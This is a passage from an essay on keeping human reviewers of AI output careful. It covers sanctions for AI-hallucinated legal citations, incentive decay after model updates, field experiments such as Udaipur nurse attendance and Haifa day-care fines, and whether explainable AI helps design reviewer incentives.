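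Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions rather than sanctions. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, and does not try to track every fake citation. Many entries record only a warning, and most involve people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. Self-represented people account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a separate collection of 100 confirmed and suspected British incidents, puts their share at 64% and that of lawyers at 18%. Lee cautions that these shares do not show which group makes more errors.

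American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. But the worldwide quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more of the recent decisions. He added 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but had only 117 from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must have been older decisions.

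### Do the sanctions deter?

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. She reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case instead of fining them. Rodriguez similarly argues that the growing number of cases shows the sanctions are too weak. But the count depends on much more than how careful lawyers are:

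cases recorded = N × u × h × d × r

N is the number of filings that people draft with AI, and u is the share they leave unchecked. h is the chance that an unchecked filing contains an invented case, d is the chance that someone notices, and r is the chance that a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Sanctions are meant to reduce u. If they halved u while N tripled, the count would still rise by half.

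AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Opponents and judges have presumably become more suspicious too, which raises d. Charlotin's fame has probably also brought him more referrals.

The fall in 2026 is no better evidence that sanctions work. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI, which would reduce h rather than u. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tried to measure this part of the problem separately. They gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the earliest models' citations were fabricated or mismatched, compared with 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late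 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which gives each filing more chances to contain a fake.

So worse lawyering cannot fully explain the rise up to 2025, and better models could still explain the fall in 2026, since the test stopped before then. Liu and colleagues think the growing number of fake filings challenges the idea that sanctions would make people careful. But they did not measure how many filings were drafted with AI or how many of those were checked, so their results do not settle the question.

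Researchers could get much closer by randomly sampling each month's filings and looking up every citation. This would remove d and r from the equation, because the sample would include fakes that nobody had noticed. Anonymous surveys could estimate AI use, and tests like the one on ChatGPT could estimate h, which would leave u. To isolate the effect of sanctions, researchers could compare courts that imposed a severe penalty with similar courts that did not, before and after the decision. They could also check how often sanctioned lawyers offend again. The legal writer Bryan Garner argues that a lawyer who has personally paid a sanction is unlikely to skip the check next time (*Bryan Garner on Words*), but this could be true even if the sanction has no effect on anyone else.

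No study appears to have audited court filings this way, but one has audited scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the citations from 2025 were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Courts probably miss a smaller share, because exposing a false citation helps the opposing lawyer's client.

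### How large a sanction must be

Becker's condition for deterrence, applied here, is that skipping the check must cost a lawyer more on average than it saves her:

h × s × F > g

Here s is the chance that an invented case leads to a sanction, F is the total cost of the sanction to the lawyer, and g is the value of the time she saves. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a brief's 20 citations takes three hours and she values her time at $200 an hour, so skipping the check saves her $600. If a fifth of unchecked briefs contain an invented case and half of those lead to a sanction, her chance of being sanctioned is one in ten, and the sanction must cost her more than $6,000 to make checking worthwhile.

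A fifth is roughly what the best mid-2024 model would produce in a brief of 20 citations, if each had a 1.23% chance of being fake. With GPT-5.1's error rate, about three-quarters of such briefs would contain a fake, and a sanction of about $1,600 would be enough. A much better model might bring the share down to one in fifty. The contracting paradox then returns, because the sanction needed rises tenfold:

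| Time needed to check | Invented case in 20% of unchecked briefs | In 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Six minutes | $200 | $2,000 |

On these assumptions, a typical fine of $3,000 is too small to make a three-hour check worthwhile. But sanctioned lawyers lose more than the fine. A six-month suspension from all practice would cost a lawyer who earns $150,000 a year about $75,000. If one sanction in ten included such a suspension, the average penalty would rise by $7,500, enough to make the check worthwhile when a fifth of unchecked briefs contain a fake citation. Clients who search for the lawyer's name will also find the sanctions order for years afterwards.

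Making the check faster works as well as raising the penalty. If software cut the check from three hours to six minutes, the typical fine would be large enough in both columns. This would be easier than multiplying fines by thirty, and it would not ruin anyone who makes an honest mistake. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, question whether harsh sanctions are justified when the substantive harm is typically small, and want courts to distinguish recklessness from honest error.

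The condition also assumes that lawyers know the risk. If a lawyer believes her software cannot invent cases, no sanction will persuade her to check its citations. This mistake is easiest to make with products sold for legal research. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which such products, some advertised as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Publicity about sanctions may therefore work partly by warning lawyers about the technology.

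### Disclosure, certification and automatic checks

Some judges require lawyers to disclose whether they used AI. In principle, courts can then examine those filings more closely, but disclosure is of little use when nearly everyone uses AI. It is also hard to verify, and lawyers may not know whether they used AI. In November 2026, English judges called a senior Crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case "unsatisfactory". According to an excerpt in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

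A certificate that someone has checked the citations is more useful, because a fake case proves it false. Rule 11 already attaches a similar promise to every signature, so a separate certificate mainly serves as a reminder. It could also help in courts that require proof of bad faith, since a lawyer who certified that she opened each case would struggle to blame carelessness if she opened none.

Courts have not agreed on whether to require certification. A federal appeals court in the South considered and rejected a rule for its whole circuit, according to Vaquill, while the appeals court in *Lnu* required certification only from the sanctioned firm, for two years. Florida has amended its rules to require filings to include a verification that their authorities exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. California's bar has proposed making the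 same check an explicit part of a lawyer's duty of candour.

If courts checked citations automatically, lawyers who file false ones would be more likely to be caught. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent running on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs and similar material. It reliably spotted nonexistent cases but had more trouble with wrong page references. Judging from its overall score, about three in five of its warnings were false alarms, and the share would probably be higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors. A court could start with the easier task of checking that each case exists and that its name matches the citation. Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, already offers free tools for checking AI's work against court records.

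If a court's software flagged a defective brief and the only consequence was having to correct it, a lawyer could leave the checking to the court and lose only a little time. The court could preserve her reason to check by recording each rejection and penalizing repeated ones. Courts can also make offending lawyers pay opponents for detecting false citations. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

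Supervising partners can act earlier than any court. A partner could have an assistant open five random citations in every brief before signing it, at almost no cost. Rule 11 gives partners some reason to do this because it makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, barring exceptional circumstances. The American Bar Association's guidance also calls for managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI.

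Judges often give the heavier penalty to whoever drafted the filing. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), the court fined the drafter $3,000 and two colleagues whose names appeared on the filing $1,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge in November 2026 found three lawyers in violation but did not fine the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. Such leniency is understandable, but a supervisory duty should deter lawyers from signing briefs they receive too late to read.

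Written policies are weaker evidence of supervision than actual checks. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee still filed invented quotations. The court fined him $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

### Why invented cases are easier to punish

Few operators of AI systems leave proof of carelessness as clear as a lawyer does by citing an invented case. Looking up every citation would expose the invented case, so the court doesn't have to estimate how many errors a careful person would make, and it almost never penalizes a lawyer who did check. A judge can also look up the citation months later and get the same answer, without any record of what the lawyer did that day.

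In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer also reads the brief, knows how to check it and wants to discredit it, all at no cost to the court. By contrast, a person whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never learn that a reviewer skipped the file. Checking by the opposing lawyer sometimes fails, though. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge issued an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on nonexistent cases, and the problem surfaced only on appeal.

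These advantages shrink when the case is real but the lawyer misdescribes it. Someone then has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the argument, and competent lawyers can disagree about that. After his invented quotations were discovered, the lawyer in Brinsa's example deleted the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. If lawyers learn to check that a case exists but still rely on a chatbot's account of the decision, the remaining errors will be about as hard for courts to prove as a reviewer's inattention is for an insurer.

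## Keeping incentives working over time

*Maintenance* of an incentive means keeping what operators gain or lose tied to appropriate behaviour as the AI system, the operators and the people who enforce the rules change. Principals set the initial amounts and inspection rates from what they know at the start, then have to notice when those facts change and adjust the scheme. A scheme may fail even if its contract stays the same. For example, courts may soon find that chatbots seldom invent cases but still misdescribe real ones. A penalty for invented citations would then leave the mistakes that matter unpunished.

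### How incentives decay

Some incentives weaken each time an update improves the AI system, which is another instance of the contracting paradox. In the earlier example, a $50 penalty for each missed error that surfaced was enough to get an effort of 0.5 from reviewers when the system's error rate was 2%. If an update cuts the rate to 0.5%, the insurer has to raise the penalty to $200 to keep reviewers as careful.

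Planted errors avoid this problem, but reviewers may learn to recognise them if the insurer copied them from mistakes that the old model made and the new one does not.

Operators also learn what the principal measures. Qi and Wang cite press reports that some organisations judge employees by how much they use AI tools, for instance by the volume of text processed. An employee can raise that number by giving the AI system more work and checking less of it. A target for overrides can instead make reviewers intervene too often. If they must override 2% of recommendations and the new model errs on 0.5%, even honest reviewers can meet the target only by rejecting correct recommendations.

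### When workers misjudge a better model

An update can make operators' beliefs about the AI system wrong overnight. Qi and Wang's *scaling paradox* arises in a model of a worker who has a fixed number of hours and wants to complete as many projects as possible. Each project takes a set-up time t₀. The AI system then attempts it, and the worker spends a time t reviewing and correcting the result. The project succeeds with probability

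1 − exp(−αs − t)

where s is the scale of the AI system and α measures how much scale helps with this kind of task. Workers know s, for instance from the version number, but have to guess α. They choose the t that they expect to give the most successes per hour, which means maximising the probability of success divided by t + t₀.

Suppose that set-up takes an hour and workers believe α is twice its true value. The formulas then give these results:

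| AI system's success rate alone | Rate workers believe | Review time they choose | Successes per 100 hours | Successes with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | – | 69 minutes | 32 | 32 |
| 18% | 33% | 32 minutes | 34 | 35 |
| 29% | 50% | None | 29 | 38 |
| 39% | 63% | None | 39 | 42 |

The upgrade from 18% to 29% leaves the workers worse off than with no AI system, because they stop reviewing too early. The next upgrade raises output again, but only because the AI system succeeds more often without them. Workers who underrate the system have a milder problem. Their output still rises with each upgrade, but more slowly.

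Qi and Wang doubt that experience will correct these beliefs, because tasks vary, new models arrive within months, and people who reject an AI system's answer often never learn whether it was right. Their model contains no data on real workers, but experiments give their view some support. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people learned to correct for misleading confidence signals from an AI system when they got immediate feedback, but a claims reviewer may wait months for an appeal or never hear of one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

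One remedy is to tell workers how often the new model fails on the tasks they do. Qi and Wang find that this reliably helps the firm when workers overrate the AI system. When workers slightly underrate it, correcting them can reduce profit, because the firm pays for every AI attempt and so wants more review per project than workers would choose. But if an insurer left its reviewers too sceptical and they later discovered the true error rate, they would have less reason to believe its next announcement. Firms could also charge workers part of the AI system's cost, which encourages more review but may lead them to stop using an expensive system.

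### Nurses, time clocks and exempt days

An incentive also loses its effect if nobody enforces it. In Udaipur, a district in Rajasthan, India, a 2003 survey found that the smallest government health centres were closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an experiment in which a local charity, Seva Mandir, recorded nurses' attendance and the district health administration agreed to punish the worst absentees.

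Nurses in the scheme had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-proof clock. Those who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence, and those who did so a second time would be suspended. Seva Mandir monitored nurses on Mondays in 33 randomly chosen centres with one nurse each, with 39 similar centres for comparison. In another 16 centres, which had two nurses each, it monitored the one on a yearly contract three days a week, with 12 centres for comparison. Field officers made unannounced visits to check who was there.

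The scheme worked well at first. From May to October 2006, visitors to the one-nurse centres found 59% of the monitored nurses present on Mondays, against 30% in the comparison centres. From November to the following June, the figure was 43% in both groups. In the two-nurse centres, attendance on monitored days fell from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007.

As attendance fell, the official records showed more broken clocks and more "exempt days", on which the nurse was supposedly doing other government work, but not more absences. Some clocks looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken clock escaped monitoring until she met Seva Mandir's staff to have it fixed, and the staff took longer and longer to find her. The number of official meetings had not risen, but nurses reported more surveys and immunisation work in the field, which nobody could verify.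 Only the nurses' superiors could reject a false exemption, and few nurses lost pay in the later months.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that health officials could not refuse a scheme that the head of the district wanted but also faced complaints from the nurses, and that accepting the nurses' excuses let the officials satisfy both. Patients put little pressure on the officials, since most had already turned to private healers, and the number of patients did not rise even while the nurses were attending.

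J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that attendance incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over them. That is a lot to infer from one district, but Seva Mandir's experience in its own schools supports it. A similar scheme there had halved teacher absence and lasted much longer. Seva Mandir wanted the teachers to attend and presumably also controlled their pay.

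An insurer should watch any category, such as "system fault" or "urgent file", that excuses a reviewer from inspection. If the share of excused files rises from 2% to 20% while the recorded failure rate stays the same, someone is probably using the category to avoid inspection.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether penalties would make AI operators careful in the first place, because a clock can verify a nurse's presence but not a reviewer's attention. It does show the risk of tests that people can recognise. In October, about 60% of monitored nurses in the one-nurse centres attended on Mondays, but fewer than 30% did on other days. Even on those other days, they attended more often than nurses in the comparison centres.

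### A fine that parents treated as a price

Introducing a small penalty can make things worse, and removing it may not undo the damage. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when some came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17, they dropped the fine without explanation.

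| Average late pickups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations but say they cannot tell from their data which is right. Parents may have feared an unstated consequence, such as losing their child's place, until the fine led them to believe that a small charge was the worst that could happen. Or they may have been reluctant to exploit a teacher's generosity until the fine made her time seem like a service they could buy. The first explanation more easily accounts for the last four weeks, after the fine was removed, because parents still knew how mild the centres were.

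The same could happen at an insurer. Suppose it inspects 5% of files, and carelessness raises the chance of failing an inspection by 70 percentage points. If reviewers vaguely fear a consequence as bad as losing $500, carelessness costs them an average of $17.50 a file and saves them effort worth $5. If the insurer then announces a fixed charge of $50 for each failure, carelessness costs only $1.75 a file, so careful reviewers have a reason to become careless.

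But the experiment does not show that penalties generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The parents were also customers, whereas an employer can dismiss a reviewer and a licensing board can stop a radiologist from practising. An insurer that introduces a small charge should make clear that reviewers can still lose their jobs for repeated failures.

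### The people who run the scheme

A claims manager may have as much reason as Udaipur's health officials to let an incentive lapse. If her department handles 100,000 files a year and inspects 5% of them at $25 each, the inspections cost $125,000. Cancelling them helps her budget immediately, but the missed errors may surface years later or in another department's accounts. Planted errors make her team look worse, and penalising a good reviewer may mean having to replace them. If the insurer pays her according to how many planted errors her team catches, she has a reason to choose easy ones or warn her staff.

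Someone outside the department should therefore choose and pay for the inspections, and report how many failures led to a penalty. A monthly count of inspections, exemptions and penalties takes minutes to read, whereas any extra people hired to watch the manager would need watching too. The count must go to someone who loses if the scheme lapses, such as an executive whose division pays for missed errors. When Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer data on the growing number of exempt days, it made no difference.

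Laux draws on democratic theory for more general safeguards. Following the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, he argues that people can trust democracies partly because elections, courts and divided powers guard against officials who misbehave. He proposes to "institutionalise" distrust in the same way for people who can change an AI-assisted decision as it is made, such as claims reviewers, and for people who review decisions afterwards, such as auditors. He has public bodies mainly in mind and proposes six principles:

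- **Justification:** an institution should have evidence that its overseers do their job, including tests of how incentives affect them.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors should rotate, so that they do not depend on pleasing one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people should decide together, which makes it harder for one person with bad motives to control the result.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no oversight body should hold all the power, and bodies with similar expertise should be able to check each other.
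- **Justiciability and accountability:** people whom a decision harms should be able to appeal or sue.
- **Transparency:** the institution should disclose whether a person really reviews the decisions and how well its overseers perform.

Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' motives but is less sure that they will improve their skill. Rotating overseers sacrifices experience, for example, and groups can amplify their members' errors. He has not tested the principles, and some could become less effective over time. If two reviewers must both confirm a refusal, each may rely on the other. Appeals may stay effective for longer because claimants want their money whatever happens to the manager's budget. But claimants have to know that they can appeal, and allegedly very few of NaviHealth's patients appealed.

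### Why successful checking tends to stop

People may also stop checking because checking has worked. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and AI developers who interact repeatedly and tend to copy the most successful strategy. Developers can build safe or unsafe systems. Users can adopt a system every time, never adopt one, or decide based on checks. The model treats trust as checking less often.

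In the main simulations, a developer gains 4 in each round that a user adopts its system. Making the system safe reduces this gain by 0.5, and an unsafe system brings a penalty of 0.1. With users who always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. But users who check every round abandon an unsafe system after the first, so its developer averages only 0.39 a round over ten rounds. With these users, a developer earns more by making its system safe, even though the penalty is small.

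Once developers build safe systems, however, users who never check do better than those who do, because each check lowers a user's payoff. As users stop checking, unsafe systems become profitable again. In the simulation, developers stayed safe when a check lowered the payoff only slightly. When it lowered the payoff by 0.5, an eighth of what users gained from a safe system, developers switched back and forth between safe and unsafe systems. When it lowered the payoff by 1, users mostly stopped checking, developers turned to unsafe systems, and users then abandoned the technology.

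Bashir and colleagues find three outcomes that can last: users reject unsafe systems, users adopt unsafe systems that still benefit them, or users adopt safe systems. They conclude that AI can be both safe and widely adopted only if the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety and checks are cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. In one strategy, users check every round until the system has been safe three times in a row, and then check a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, this takes an average of 4.75 checks over ten rounds.

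Random experimentation helped too. In a version where users and developers learned by trial and error, 56% of developers stayed safe even when checking lowered a user's payoff by 2, if everyone tried a random strategy a tenth of the time. The random choices kept some users checking when most had stopped.

The model describes customers and developers rather than employees and employers, and represents regulators only as a fixed penalty. An insurer could still enter a similar cycle if it cut inspections after a good year and its reviewers noticed. The insurer could prevent this by setting a minimum inspection rate that managers cannot lower.

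### What to do after a model update

A deployer needs to know about an update before it can respond. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for reducing automation bias. The insurer may therefore want a contract that requires the developer to announce changes in advance. After each update, it could take these steps:

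1. Reopen a random sample of files and measure the error rate for each kind of claim. If the new model errs on 0.5% of files, a sample of 2,000 would contain about ten errors, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2% and 0.9%. At $25 a file, even this rough estimate costs $50,000.
2. Ask reviewers how often they think the new model is wrong, tell them the measured rate, and see whether they change how they work. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) warns that feedback may not change people's stated beliefs, or may change them without changing how much people rely on the AI system.
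3. Measure how many fresh planted errors reviewers catch and how long a careful review now takes.
4. Recalculate the rewards and penalties that depend on the error rate.
5. Compare the numbers of excused files, cancelled inspections and unpunished failures with those before the update.

Systems with similar overall error rates can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An insurer that looked only at accuracy would have treated the two systems as nearly the same.

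The insurer should also replace its planted errors and retire each one after a few uses. The replacements should preferably be mistakes that inspectors have found in the new model's own recommendations, because absurd mistakes may make reviewers distrust good recommendations. In an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who had just rejected AI advice that contradicted a firm belief changed their estimates on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, so the danger may be small.

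Random inspections can help show whether reviewers recognise the tests. If the insurer inspects 5% of 100,000 files a year and the AI system errs on 0.5%, inspectors can expect to find about 25 real errors. Suppose reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors but only ten of those 25. The gap would be unlikely to be due to chance, so either the reviewers recognise the tests or the real errors are harder to find, and in both cases the insurer needs more realistic tests.

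### When to remove the human check

A human check is worth its cost if

p × q × L > k

where p is the AI system's error rate, q is the chance that a reviewer catches an error under incentives the insurer can sustain, and L is the harm from a missed error. The full cost of a review is k. It might be $11.50 a file, made up of $10 in wages and $1.50 for inspections and bonuses. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and each missed error does $2,000 of harm, the check saves $32 a file at an error rate of 2% but only $8 at 0.5%. It stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.7%. L must include the harm to claimants, even if the law does not make the insurer pay for it.

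The insurer could still keep the check for the files where errors are concentrated. If a tenth of the files contain nine-tenths of the errors, those files have an error rate of 4.5% when the overall rate is 0.5%. Reviewing one of them saves $72, while reviewing any other file saves less than $1. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends individual approval for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and lighter supervision for other decisions.

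In Qi and Wang's model, a worker who needs an hour to set up a project should stop reviewing once the AI system succeeds on half of the projects by itself, because starting another project then produces more successes than reviewing does. If each AI attempt costs a fifth of what the firm earns from a success, the firm wants review to continue until the AI succeeds on 60% by itself. These thresholds are low because a failed project in the model does no further harm, so they would be far too low for a radiologist, whose mistakes can harm patients.

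Sometimes no affordable incentive makes people check carefully, even when a careful check would be worth its cost. If reviewers recognise every test and catch only 5% of real errors, then at an error rate of 2% the check saves $2 a file but costs $11.50, and claimants wrongly believe that someone has considered their case. The insurer should then spend the money on safeguards that do not depend on a reviewer's attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a human in the loop "often impractical" and describes sandboxing, which limits what an AI agent can do. An insurer could let its AI system pay claims but not refuse them. If no safeguard reduces the harm enough, the insurer should stop using the system for those decisions. Once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, they will rule out removing the overseer entirely from high-risk systems.

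Removing the check is hard to reverse because people lose the skill of reviewing claims without practice. The World Economic Forum gives a similar warning about oversight in general. Even after removing the check, the insurer should have people decide a random sample of files without seeing the AI system's recommendation. This would maintain their skills and let the insurer find out if an update made the system worse.

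## What explanations of an AI system tell the designer of incentives

An insurer can learn how often its model errs by reopening a random sample of files, but not why it errs. The field of *explainable AI* tries to explain why, and many regulators want such explanations too. The person who sets rewards and penalties for claims reviewers needs them much less. The arguments for this view come partly from contract theory and partly from writers on AI governance, who were mostly discussing the companies behind AI systems rather than the employees who use them.

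### Workings, records and human actions

In 2019 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, sorted the useful explanations into three broad kinds:

- Accounts of *human actions* cover who built, sold and operated a system, and what they did. At an insurer, they would include who approved the model and how many minutes reviewers get for each file.
- Accounts of *inputs and outputs* cover what went into the model and what came out. The insurer can keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or change a claimant's age and see whether the recommendation changes.
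- Accounts of *workings* cover how the model gets from one to the other. Engineers can build a model from rules that people can read, or fit a simpler, readable model to imitate an opaque one.

The claim that explanations add little to the design of incentives applies to explanations of how a model works, including the borderline case in which someone alters the inputs to find out why the model refused a particular insurance claim. It does not apply to counts of right and wrong recommendations, which the insurer needs.

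Bryson considers it useless to explain an AI system by describing what every weight, or numerical setting learned in training, does. When auditors examine a bank, she points out, they ask for its accounts, not a map of its employees' synapses. According to InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, she has since said much the same about audits under European law. Those audits check whether a company followed good practice, what tests it ran and how it knew a product was ready. Bryson would let vendors decide how much of a model's workings to reveal, as long as the law holds them accountable for what their systems do.

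The comparison with a bank is less reassuring when applied to operators, because there is no record of how closely a reviewer read a medical report, as there is of each payment in a bank's books. The insurer can account only for the human actions that are monitored and has to infer the rest.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that people can govern a system even when its workings are opaque. People choose to build a system for some purpose and decide that it is good enough. Others can examine those decisions by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they know that the system meets its goals in practice. Outsiders can also compare inputs, outputs and results. Kroll's example is COMPAS, American software that scores how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. Although the formula was a trade secret, the news organisation ProPublica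 found that the software wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

Kroll concludes that explanations of a system's behaviour are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it in context. They can mislead, because a wrong answer may come with a plausible explanation. But Kroll admits that the people who need records of a system's design often cannot get them, and that authorities may ignore good evidence. District officials in Udaipur ignored the data on nurses' exempt days.

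### What the designer has to know

Applied to operators, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reward or penalty works by changing what operators expect to gain or lose from the acts open to them.
2. To choose one, the designer has to know what those acts are, what they cost the operator and what they bring, how much harm an error does, and which observable facts distinguish careful operators from careless ones.
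3. An account of a model's workings describes how data become a recommendation, and contains almost none of this information.

An account of the model therefore adds little to the design of incentives. The first premise is close to a definition. The second may be incomplete, since people also respond to distrust and unfairness, but an account of the model would not reveal those reactions either. Most of the dispute is about the word "almost" in the third premise.

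| What the insurer has to know | How it can find out | What an account of the model's workings adds |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers are able to do | Look at the software and the job rules | Nothing |
| What care costs them | Time careful reviews | Nothing |
| What they gain or lose | Look at pay, dismissals and promotions | Nothing |
| How much harm an error does | Follow up wrong decisions | Nothing |
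| How often the model errs | Reopen random files | Perhaps a hint about where to look |
| How often reviewers catch errors | Plant errors | Perhaps a hint about which errors they could have caught |
| Which facts reveal carelessness | Compare the logs and notes of reviewers who pass and fail inspections | Very little |

Suppose one insurer's software adds up points by a fixed formula, and another's is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Both err on the same 2% of files, and the reviewers at both companies see only the recommendation. As in the earlier example, the penalty for missed errors must exceed $1,000 at both companies to make careful reading worthwhile, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the software reached its answer.

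### Holmström's test

In *Moral Hazard and Observability*, Holmström also worked out when an extra piece of evidence belongs in a contract. Suppose the principal sees the result x and some further signal y. Let f(x, y; e) be the probability of seeing both when the agent's effort is e. The signal is worthless if this probability splits into two parts:

f(x, y; e) = g(x; e) × h(x, y)

Effort appears only in the first part, which does not contain the signal y, so someone who already knows the result learns nothing more about effort from y. If the probability does not split this way, even a noisy signal can improve the contract, provided that it costs nothing to collect and the agent dislikes risk.

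A reviewer's notes can give evidence of effort beyond whether the reviewer caught an error. If two reviewers missed the same error, the one whose notes discuss the right document probably read more of the file. An explanation of how the model works seems certain not to give such evidence, because the model made its recommendation before the reviewer opened the file, and nothing the reviewer did could have changed the explanation.

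However, an explanation that does not depend on the operator's effort can still help the designer judge that effort if it shows how hard the AI system's error was to catch. Rainfall, for example, does not depend on how hard a farm worker tries, but a poor harvest after good rain reflects worse on the worker than a poor harvest in a drought. Rainfall passes Holmström's test because it carries information about ε, the part of the result x = e + ε that is due to luck.

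### Errors that nobody would have caught

Suppose that of every 100 wrong recommendations, 80 are findable. The model may have missed a letter on page 14, and anyone who reads page 14 will notice. The other 20 are not, perhaps because the hospital entered the wrong diagnosis and nothing in the file contradicts it. Careful reviewers catch every findable error, while careless ones catch 30 of the 80. Care therefore raises the overall chance of catching an error from 30% to 80%, as in the earlier examples.

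| Errors missed out of 100 | Findable | Not findable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Careless reviewer | 50 | 20 | 70 |

If the insurer knows only that a reviewer missed an error, it has moderate evidence of carelessness, since careless reviewers miss three and a half times as many errors as careful ones. If it also knows whether the error was findable, the miss is proof of carelessness when the error was findable and no evidence of it when the error was not.

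Knowing which errors a careful reviewer could have found does not reduce the penalty needed. The additional errors that careless reviewers miss are all findable, so if half of missed errors surface and care costs $5 a file, the penalty must still exceed $1,000. But this knowledge does let the designer spare careful reviewers penalties for errors that nobody would have caught. Without it, a careful reviewer who handles 2,500 files a year sees 50 wrong recommendations, misses ten of them, and pays $5,000 for the five that surface.

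The insurer can add $5,000 to the salary and get it back in penalties. It must also compensate the reviewer for risk, since a reviewer may pay two penalties in a year or eight depending on luck, and it does not get that compensation back. If a reviewer would give up $500 a year to avoid the risk, sorting the errors perfectly is worth $500 a year to the insurer, or $100 for each of the five that surfaced. If an engineer needs two hours at $100 an hour to trace one error, tracing it costs $200, twice what the answer is worth.

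The insurer could instead give the file, with the same wrong recommendation, to three other reviewers who do not know that it is a test. At 12 minutes each and $50 an hour, this costs $30. If any of them catches the error, it was findable. If all three are careless, all three will miss a findable error about a quarter of the time, and the insurer will wrongly excuse their colleague. It can reduce this risk by paying them for catching the error, since it now knows the right answer and can treat the error as a planted one.

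Asking other reviewers also addresses the right question, which is whether a person could have noticed the error. That depends only loosely on what caused it. A baffling fault in a neural network may lead it to pay a claim for an operation on a patient who had already died, which any reader would spot, while a simple and well-understood fault, such as a missing page in a scanned file, may leave no visible trace.

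Explanations are more likely to be useful when nobody can repeat the case. After the Therac-25 overdoses, investigators could not ask other technicians to treat the same patients again. Even then, a record of what the screen had shown would have done much to clear the technicians. In the Uber crash, investigators judged the driver by how many seconds an attentive person would have had to react, but they needed the software's inconsistent classifications to judge Uber. An automatic explanation that cost a few cents would also be cheaper than three reviewers, if it were reliable and someone could translate it into what the operator could have seen.

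### Understanding the system and wanting to check it

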